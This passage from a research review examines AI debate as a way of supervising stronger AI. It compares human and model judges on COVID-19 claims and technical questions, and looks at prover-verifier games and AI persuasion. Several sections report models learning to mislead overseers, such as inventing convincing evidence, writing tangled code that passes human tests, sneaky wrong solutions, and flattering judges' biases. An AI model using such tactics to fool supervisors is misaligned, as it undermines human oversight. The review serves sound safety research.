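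A judge's flaws also hold back the honest side. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspected that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway. A better critic may therefore add little until the judge improves.

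Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that letting a strong model judge itself fails as a way to avoid some of these problems. Zhou attributes this to a structural flaw, which is that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown doesn't reliably reflect whether the answer is correct. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness on mathematics problems in 2023.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists what debate training would need before a developer could argue that it rewards the right behaviour. These requirements include guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour, a solution to the obfuscated-arguments problem, and good human input. A model judge can supply the millions of verdicts that training requires, but someone still has to show that those verdicts are good enough to replace human input.

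## Human and model judges compared again, 2025–2026

The training experiments had no human judges, and the people in Khan and colleagues' study had no opinions about the stories they judged. Two later studies compared people and models on questions of fact. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, used claims about COVID-19, on which many people have firm views. Carro and colleagues used ten technical subjects that most people know little about. Debate made people more accurate in both studies, though by less than in 2024. The results for models varied and depended heavily on each model's existing knowledge or the beliefs the researchers assigned it.

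### People with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones, and another was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

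The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o. They could cite web pages, including misinformation, but the judges couldn't read the pages. Each session lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions. Before and after each session, they said whether the claim was true and how confident they were. Each method had 448 sessions. The table shows judge accuracy.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
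|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The abstract's figures for debate's benefit, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Neither the 4.7-point gap (p = 0.2) nor the difference between the groups in debate's advantage (p = 0.13) was statistically significant.

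Consultancy failed because people were poor at telling good advice from bad. The researchers' counts imply that people accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Mainstream judges accepted wrong answers 71% of the time and sceptics 53%. In the 140 sessions where a person started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the person kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

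Debate's 10-point lead may be partly due to its judges having more practice and being a selected group. Everyone did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 people for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The 7-point gain within debates is more reliable because it was measured on the same people before and after, though a less selected group might have gained less.

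The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy. Someone's opinion of vaccines is a weak predictor of whether they know, for example, which sex produces more antibodies. The evidence can have directly contradicted a sceptic's convictions on only a few of the claims, so this was a fairly mild test of whether debate can overcome strong prior beliefs.

Debate also improved people's calibration, which the researchers measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate lowered the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. Even after a debate, people scored only slightly better than if they had always said 50%, and they were still overconfident when they felt most sure.

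### Models playing the participants

Rahman and colleagues then had models judge the same claims. Some judges were ordinary copies of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Others were copies of GPT-4o that each imitated one participant. The researchers gave each of these copies the participant's age, education, politics, religion and other details, along with their answers to questions about COVID-19, and told it to judge as that person.

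| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o imitating the participants | 77.3% |
| The same, with debaters who knew whom it was imitating | 78.5% |

The imitators were significantly more accurate than the people they imitated, by 7 to 8 points. The researchers concluded that such judges might be useful for supervising advanced AI. But the result counts against using them as stand-ins for people, because a good imitation of a participant would also make that person's mistakes.

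People and ordinary GPT-4o were almost equally accurate, but that doesn't mean one could replace the other, because they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of the claims after a debate. If their errors had been unrelated, two judges who are each right 70% of the time would still have agreed on about 58% of the claims, with both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. The actual agreement was only about 10 percentage points higher.

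In debate, imitation didn't bring the models' verdicts closer to the participants'. The imitators agreed with their own participants on 66.1% of claims, compared with about 61% expected if their errors were unrelated. In consultancy, imitation raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. The researchers tested these rates against 50%, which is too low a baseline for judges who are both right more than half the time. A more useful comparison would be the rate at which two people agree on the same claim, which the agreement table doesn't include.

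Telling the debaters about the judge made little difference to accuracy, though they might still have adapted their arguments to please the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an earlier study of subjective questions led by Carro, models preferred to defend the position a judge would favour over the one they had held before. The judges in that study were also personas. Rahman and colleagues suggested repeating the test with human judges whose beliefs the debaters know, which would address the 2019 worry that debaters will learn to flatter a judge's biases.

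People judged only the COVID-19 claims, while models also judged 184 claims about climate change. On both subjects, the models were more accurate when a consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Their accuracy varied less in debates. GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first.

### Ten technical subjects

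Carro and colleagues wanted questions on which people's prior beliefs were weaker. Their ten topics included supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, and then ten pairs of narrower statements that followed from them.

For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement is that people have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and the false one is that nobody has done this reliably. One narrower pair is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and gave up after deciding the idea wasn't viable.

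Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote simultaneously, in three rounds of up to 100 words each, because taking turns had favoured the second speaker in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. Each debater had to argue consistently with the general statement on its side, so that the two couldn't drift towards the same position. In the aircraft debate, the debater on the false side therefore had to deny that a working supersonic airliner had ever existed.

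The debates had no hidden text and no verified quotes. In one debate, the honest side wrote that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which confident speaker to believe.

The researchers recruited native English speakers online as human judges and told them not to look anything up. Each person judged only one session, so nothing they learned in one session could affect their judgment of another. The judges first chose between the two general statements, which showed whether they began with the right or wrong general belief. The researchers aimed for a roughly even split. The judges then chose between the narrower statements, read the session and chose again.

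The table shows accuracy on the narrower statements. For groups that also had a discussion, "after" means after the debate but before the discussion.

| Session | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
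| Debate, then a question about a related topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The researchers report 507 participants, but these groups add up to 493. They removed some responses at random to balance the groups, which may explain the other 14.

### How much people gained

In the main result, 19 of the 92 people in the plain debate group switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way, a significant change (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). But the group's score of 57.6% is not very high. With 92 people, guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

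Adding the two discussion groups gives a better estimate, because up to that point their members had done the same things as the 92 people in the plain debate group. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people switched to the right statement and 25 switched away from it. The gain for people is therefore clearly real, but it is about 10 points rather than 16, because the plain debate group happened to have the largest gain of the three.

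Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. The advantage of debate over consultancy is less certain than the separate results suggest. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points, which could easily be chance with groups of 92 and 80. The change in accuracy was 18.8 points better with debate than with consultancy, which is just significant in a rough test (p of about 0.03), but the debate group also started 10 points lower and had more room to improve.

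These gains are much smaller than the 28 points that people gained in early 2024, but the 2024 judges had been screened, had weeks of practice and could rely on verified quotes. The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues had none of these advantages. The experiment can't show which advantage mattered most, but the difference fits the older idea that debate works best when the judge has something to check.

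People who began with the wrong general belief improved the most. In the plain debate group, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the accuracy of those who began with the right belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. In every human experiment, people who began with the wrong belief were still right less than half the time at the end.

The researchers also tested whether a debate helps people with questions beyond the claim it covers. The 89 people in the last row of the table read one debate and then answered a question about a different narrow topic in the same subject. They scored 58.4%, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. The researchers wrote that the benefit "appeared to transfer" because this score was close to the plain debate group's. But the plausible difference between the two groups ranges from 15 points worse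 to 13 points better, so the result doesn't establish whether the benefit transferred.

Judges in the plain debate and human discussion groups who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A developer could therefore act only on confident verdicts, but just 28% of verdicts reached 85% confidence.

### Eight models on the same questions

Carro and colleagues had five commercial models and three small open models judge the same debates. Each model judged about 200 debates, covering the 100 topics with the arguments in both orders. The table shows the results for models given no initial beliefs.

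| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |

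People gained more than any model but still finished below seven of the eight, although Qwen2.5-7B was only one point ahead. The five commercial models finished at least 21 points above people. Their training data probably covered these subjects, so they could learn little from a debate. People gained more partly because they had more errors to correct. GPT-5.2 cut its errors by more than a third, while the 92 people cut theirs by a little over a quarter.

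The three small models failed largely because they preferred whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second, compared with a starting score of 74.4%. Its average decline therefore reflects position bias more than its ability to weigh arguments. Under the same condition, Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order.

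Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that also judged consultancies. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, a significant drop, and ended up about the same as after debate. The researchers' conclusion that debate didn't beat consultancy for models is therefore based on a single judge.

### Models with assigned beliefs

A model that already knows the answer can't show whether debate corrects a mistaken judge. Carro and colleagues therefore assigned beliefs to the models, mainly by giving them a true or false general belief and telling them to respond "authentically from this perspective". Before the verdict, the researchers told the models to ignore their general knowledge and use only that belief and the debate, though they could change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

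The table shows how the five commercial models and the 92 people did when they began with a wrong or a right general belief.

| Judge | Wrong belief, before and after | Right belief, before and after | Everyone, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
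| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Two of the five models improved significantly when their starting scores were near 50%, like those of people. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, almost the same as the rise from 48.5% to 58.6% among the 324 people. GPT-5.2 was the only model to improve significantly without an assigned belief, but it did not improve significantly with one. When its assigned belief was wrong, debate moved it further from the truth.

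Beliefs assigned to models don't seem to work like people's own beliefs. The models' first answers on the narrower statements matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. The models also gave up a wrong belief much less often than people did. This may reflect the instructions more than any conviction, because the models were told both to keep their perspective and to revise it. The researchers acknowledged that the models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory.

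The researchers also tried persona capping on the three small models, which changes a model's internal activity instead of its instructions. They recorded that activity while the model played a character, such as someone with a lifelong fear of flying, and subtracted its activity as an ordinary assistant. The difference gave them a direction, and they kept the model's activity along it at or above a minimum while the model judged. Persona capping alone gave the model the intended belief only 58% of the time, compared with 76% to 79% for methods that included a written belief. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the small models under any method.

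### Votes and discussions

One of the 2019 questions was how people can judge better together. Carro and colleagues tested votes and discussions with both human and model judges. For the human votes, they sorted 216 people who had already read debates into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes, either equally or weighted by confidence, without running a new experiment.

In the discussion group, two to four people who had read the same debate talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. In the mixed version, one person talked with two models that argued for opposite statements. The model panels had three or seven judges with assigned beliefs. Judges with the correct belief outnumbered the others by one in half of the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest.

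| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, equal votes | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People in discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two models (person's accuracy) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, equal votes | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Three copies, votes weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
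| Three copies in discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies that had to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies in discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models, in discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Human judges were most accurate when they voted, and the gains from before to after the debate were significant. Most of that gain came from the debate. If each person is right 58.6% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% that people reached with equal votes. Human voters therefore seem to have made fairly independent mistakes, as they did in 2024.

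People's average confidence rose from 66 to 71 during discussion, but their accuracy stayed the same. A developer who wants better verdicts from people would do better to collect separate votes, which also takes less time to organise.

Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion mostly produced conformity. In panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges switched 54% of the time. Under this rule, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% for panels that began with a majority holding the right belief.

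The researchers also found that, in panels of three copies, minority judges given the right belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those given the wrong belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. The difference wasn't significant after correction, and in mixed panels it went the other way. If it were real, it would suggest that wrong answers were more persuasive than right ones. That would be bad for debate, which assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

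Discussion clearly helped only one model panel, a mixed panel of seven judges, which gained 6 points. This suggests that variety matters more than panel size, since increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. The mixed panels varied both the models and their demographic descriptions, so the researchers couldn't tell which kind of variety helped. They also didn't test simple voting with mixed panels, although voting had worked best for human judges.

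### How far the title holds

The title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is partly right. People did correct their judgments, and the pooled groups are stronger evidence of this than the 92 people alone. But some models also improved, GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. The abstract more accurately calls the results for models "mixed."

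The researchers tested each kind of judge separately and didn't test whether people and models differed in how much they gained. People's gain was significant and most of the models' gains weren't, but that doesn't establish a difference between them. A rough calculation from the researchers' figures suggests that people gained more than Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell. The difference between people's gain of 10 points and GPT-5.2's gain of 5.6 points could be due to chance.

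It is also uncertain whether some of these judges count as weaker, since the researchers acknowledged that the commercial models were not far behind Claude Opus 4.5. They suggested that debate may work best at an intermediate gap, where the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 might then be too close to the debaters and the small models too far behind. But people gained the most, and they presumably have the largest gap in knowledge, so the pattern would have to depend on more than one kind of ability. The researchers called this explanation tentative.

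The answer key is another weakness, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA's website and no subject expert checked them. According to the statement marked as true in the aircraft example, the American ban constrained an existing market in the 1970s. But the honest debater dated the ban to 1973 and the start of Concorde's commercial service to 1976, so a careful judge could notice the conflict and doubt the right answer. Nobody measured how experts would score on these questions, so it is unknown how much of the gap between people and a well-informed judge the debates closed.

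The comparison is therefore most useful for showing how the choice of judge affects the result. A study with only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges would have found that debate didn't help, while one with only Gemini 2.5 Pro and an assigned belief would have found a gain of nearly 10 points. Neither study's data would have shown which result applied to people.

### Renewed calls for research on people

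Irving, who had written the 2019 call with Askell, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute by 2025. On 1 August 2025 he published the institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda, a set of research areas for the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million. *Cognitive Science* proposes research to map the limits of human supervision and find ways round them. It lists prior beliefs, limited attention and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error in training signals, and calls for work on designing evaluation procedures that reduce this error.

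In 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, made the broader argument in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Developers use human judgment at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, yet researchers have hardly examined how those judgments work. They proposed a research programme on five bottlenecks:

- people's judgments are biased and change with context;
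- people hold different values and dispute them;
- people have limited attention and can review only so much;
- people are poor at imagining what would have happened otherwise;
- people can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

The COVID-19 experiment covers one of these, biased judgment, and the study of ten technical subjects covers another, verification without expertise. Neither deals with contested values, because both needed questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues left out politically divisive questions for that reason and plan a separate study of them, which would have to measure something other than accuracy, such as bias or fairness.

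*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* is a workshop proposal for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting. Its organisers, several of them from the institute or its partner universities, described it as "a call to arms" and wrote that cognitive scientists had studied the relevant questions for decades but had played little part in how companies develop AI. Two of their four questions were how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones and what human feedback measures, given that irrelevant alternatives and starting numbers can shift people's choices. They set aside half an hour for participants to discuss which experiments would advance the field most, but didn't prescribe any themselves.

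The most specific open questions concern juries. In their separate paper on judge hacking, Voudouris, Witte and Akata left open whether to weight votes by confidence, whether panels need variety, whether judges should talk to each other and whether to mix people with models. Carro and colleagues present their panels as first evidence on all four. Weighting votes by confidence worked best for people, and variety helped the models. Discussion didn't help people, and adding models to a human discussion brought no significant gain.

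Their study is the clearest example so far of a debate experiment that takes up the institute's agenda, though its funding came from a Brazilian research centre and other sources, not from the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* page lists applications to the fund as closed, with reopening expected in summer 2026.

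## What results from model judges can show about human judgment

Applying results from model judges to people takes an argument of roughly this form:

1. The gap between a weaker model and the stronger models it judges resembles the gap between people and more capable AI systems.
2. The effect of a debate depends on the size of that gap and on the protocol, whatever kind of judge reads it.
3. Results from model judges therefore carry over to human judges.

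Researchers rarely spell this out. Kenton and colleagues relied on it when they called their judges stand-ins, and OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments relied on the first premise. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave three reasons for using a small model in place of people. First, developers already use models as judges on a scale people can't match. Second, researchers can vary the gap by choosing models of different sizes. Third, making an advanced system's output checkable by a weaker model may also make it easier for people to check. Only the third reason is a claim about people, and the team tested it on people.

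### Whether the gaps are alike

The first premise is most plausible when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. A person and a model who haven't read a story lack the same information, and a quote from the story helps both.

Gaps in ability are harder to compare. Kirchner and colleagues measured the gap between their models by the computing power used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Their method worked when the checking model had used about a thousandth as much as the model it checked. When it had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into nonsense. When the two models were the same size, the checker didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suggested that a very small model may be unable to check anything, and that a model as large as the one it checks makes mistakes the other can easily predict. They also said that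 poorly tuned settings might be to blame.

So the size of the gap matters, but nobody can place people on this scale. A nurse reading an AI system's medical advice, for example, might be more like the checker at a thousandth or the one at a ten-thousandth.

Experimenters also weaken human judges in ways that don't apply to models. People in the OpenAI experiment had 45 seconds to check a school mathematics problem that most of them could presumably have solved with more time. Extra time helps much less when a person can't follow a proof. In the study of ten technical subjects, the gap was reversed, because the five commercial models knew more before the debate than people did after it.

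### Whether the kind of judge matters

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers a way to test the second premise by separating the chance that a check would expose a false claim from the chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

Suppose someone claims that a conference schedule meets 20 requirements, but it breaks one. An organiser who checks a requirement at random has a 5% chance of picking the broken one, and over ten such checks the chance is about 40%, whoever the judge is. If she overlooks one in five conflicts, her chance of catching the error falls to about 34%. If she also sees a conflict that isn't there in 2% of her checks, she will reject a correct schedule about 18% of the time over ten checks. These last two figures depend on her own error rates, which can't be inferred from a model's. The researchers ran simulations in which a model did the checking,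 and said these couldn't estimate how reliable people are because no person took part.

For a debate to work, the debaters have to bring the decisive fact to the judge, and the judge has to recognise it. In most of the debates that human judges got wrong in early 2024, the debaters' part failed because the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. In the logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly, the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the model still made a logical error. Results about the debaters' part should carry over between judges, because they concern what the debaters wrote, but results about the judge's part may not.

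In an early 2024 comparison, debate helped people and GPT-4-Turbo by about the same amount, but consultancy, which uses a single adviser, added 18 points for people and 6 for GPT-4-Turbo. A researcher with only the model's results would have correctly predicted how much debate helps people but underestimated the benefit of consultancy by 12 points.

The choice of judge also matters when every judge is a model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge, comparing eight models, plus two for reference, on four collections of judgments. No model came first on all four. Enlarging Alibaba's Qwen3 from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy on one test of deliberately tricky answer pairs from 46.3% to 61.7%. Further enlargements brought no reliable gain, and neither did three successive updates of MiniMax-M2.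 If replacing a model with its successor has such unpredictable effects, replacing it with a person would probably change the result too.

The second premise is therefore false as stated. Some evidence, mainly from the comparison between debate and consultancy, supports the weaker claim that a protocol that clearly beats another with model judges will usually beat it with human judges too.

### Training against a stand-in and testing on people

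In two experiments outside debate, researchers tested the conclusion directly by training a model against a stand-in for people and then showing people the results.

The OpenAI experiment was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems, using known answers. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The next round's verifier was trained partly on those solutions, so it learned to resist the tricks used in earlier rounds.

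In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times her age, and Shawna's father is five times Shawna's age, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one used five as the multiplier both times and got 75, with no arithmetic errors.

The researchers then collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors on solutions from the helpful role, some correct and some with honest mistakes. They also trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions became hard to read. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. When the prover was trained against the small verifier, people judged its solutions about as accurately as those it wrote before training,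 but it achieved about half the accuracy gain of the answer-only prover. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding this loss of accuracy by training a separate model to rewrite finished solutions in a checkable form.

This is good evidence that readability for a small model can carry over to people. The evidence that deception carries over is weaker. People got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it. The researchers called the pilot potentially flawed. In the same pilot, people's accuracy didn't change significantly on solutions from a version of the game without assigned roles, although training in that version had made the verifier somewhat harder to fool.

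Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that deception carries over when the stand-in is modelled on people. They trained small models to answer reading questions and write programs, using three stand-ins for human approval:

- a reward model trained on the human judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected;
- a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena;
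- for programs, a rule that approved any program passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Those judging the reading answers could see the passage and had three minutes. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

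| Stand-in used in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human judges (reading) | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Model of Chatbot Arena votes (reading) | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests (programs) | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' answers were barely more correct than before, but people approved them more often. With the first stand-in, people's overall error rate on the reading questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between the two options. Reduced effort doesn't explain why people judged less accurately, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

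Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but on the reading task they learned to invent more convincing evidence and to keep their arguments consistent. On the programming task, they learned to write tangled code that passed the tests people usually try. These were ordinary tricks that worked on people, whereas Valentine had expected debaters to find strange tricks that work only on language models.

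Neither experiment included a critic. In a Google DeepMind experiment, adding a critic slowed the proposer's exploitation of a model judge. A critic might therefore have protected the readers too, but the DeepMind experiment had no human judges.

### A good stand-in makes people's mistakes

The programming rule was an unusually good stand-in for human judges. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. People's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. The rule therefore predicted human approval better than the program's correctness did, so a model trained on the rule learned what people overlook.

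Improving a model judge for one of its two uses can make it worse for the other. A model that replaces people in an experiment should make the mistakes they make, while one that supervises another system should make as few mistakes as possible.

The same conflict affects attempts to replace a study's participants with models. In the COVID-19 experiment, the copies of GPT-4o that imitated participants were more accurate than the participants, which made them worse replacements. Equal average accuracy can also mislead, because ordinary GPT-4o was as accurate as the participants but often disagreed with them about individual claims.

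Researchers mostly choose model judges for their price or general ability, so these judges aren't designed to stand in for people. Michael and colleagues' plan to train a judge on human decisions came closer to building a stand-in. Wen and colleagues' results show why people would need to keep checking such a judge. Their judge was modelled on careful human judges, but training a model to score well with it still made people's verdicts less accurate.

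### What model judges are good for

Model judges are useful for screening debate protocols even if they don't behave exactly like people. As an invented example, suppose researchers have 20 ideas for improving debate, 4 of which would help human judges. A model judge approves 3 of those 4 and also 4 of the 16 useless ones. The researchers can then run human trials on 7 ideas and find 3 that work. If they had picked 7 at random, they would have found 1.4 on average. Saving that much work matters when a single human study takes more than a thousand hours of judging.

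Screening protocols with a model judge goes wrong when a protocol helps people but not the model. A team that screened with Claude Sonnet 4 on the ten technical subjects would have dropped debate, although it helped people. Using several model judges of different ability lowers this risk. Choosing questions they can't already answer also helps, because a model that gets 85% right on its own has little room to improve with any protocol.

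Model judges can also reveal flaws in a debate protocol. If debaters learn to win by exploiting one judge, developers know the protocol allows this and can try to fix it before involving people. Success with a model judge is less informative because it might depend on that judge.

If the future overseer is a model, researchers don't need to argue that results from model judges apply to people, although a person still has to decide which judge to trust.

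### Who checks the model judge

A developer can test a model judge against an answer key, but debate is meant for questions without one. The developer can instead compare the judge with people, and the result depends on how well those people judge.

Yang and colleagues measured how well models agreed with people and how well people agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a broad collection of questions, the best model scored 0.753 and people scored 0.920 with one another, so the model had room to improve. On a set of technical answers, the best model scored 0.620 and people 0.562. That could mean that the model judges technical answers better than people do, or that the human labels are too unreliable to test the model.

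Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tried to assess model judges without human labels. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions, had models compare every pair in both orders, and counted contradictions. When the six answers came from one model and were hard to tell apart, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models then, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs. People did no better, and on complex tasks their verdicts were inconsistent on about a third of pairs.

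Inconsistency is a useful warning sign. Across thirteen models, the more consistent judges tended to do better on a test with known answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.80. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would pick the same answer whichever came first, and would rank any set of answers without contradiction.

The most direct check is still the test in the 2018 proposal, which shows a model and a person the same debates and compares their verdicts. With 400 debates, a researcher could estimate agreement to within about 5 percentage points. Judging them would take people only about 60 hours at the pace of the judges in early 2024. If the debaters are learning, one test isn't enough, because a model judge that matches people at the start of training may stop matching them once the debaters have adapted to it. People would have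 to judge new debates throughout training, as Michael and colleagues proposed.

Researchers should also check the software that processes a judge's verdicts. Yang and colleagues had pairs of models debate their verdicts for up to three rounds, and Qwen3-1.7B's final decisions became 31.7 points more accurate when it was paired with a much stronger model. But whenever the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it kept no log of how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore didn't claim that the discussion caused the improvement.

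### AI persuaders and human persuaders

In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters until AI systems could argue in ordinary language. In 2023, human debaters were still better than GPT-4. AI systems have since become more persuasive than people in text.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The fourth experiment measured real donations to a charity, and AI raised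 more than three times as much as professional canvassers.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to replies about as long and as slow as the debaters' own. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. The researchers concluded that most of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster.

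These conversations had no opponent and no right answer, so they can't show whether AI makes people believe false things. But they show that human debaters are now too weak to stand in for AI debaters in tests of human judges. They also give some direct evidence about the gap in the first premise. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A supervisor who knows much less than the system would be in the first group.

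### The 2019 questions, one by one

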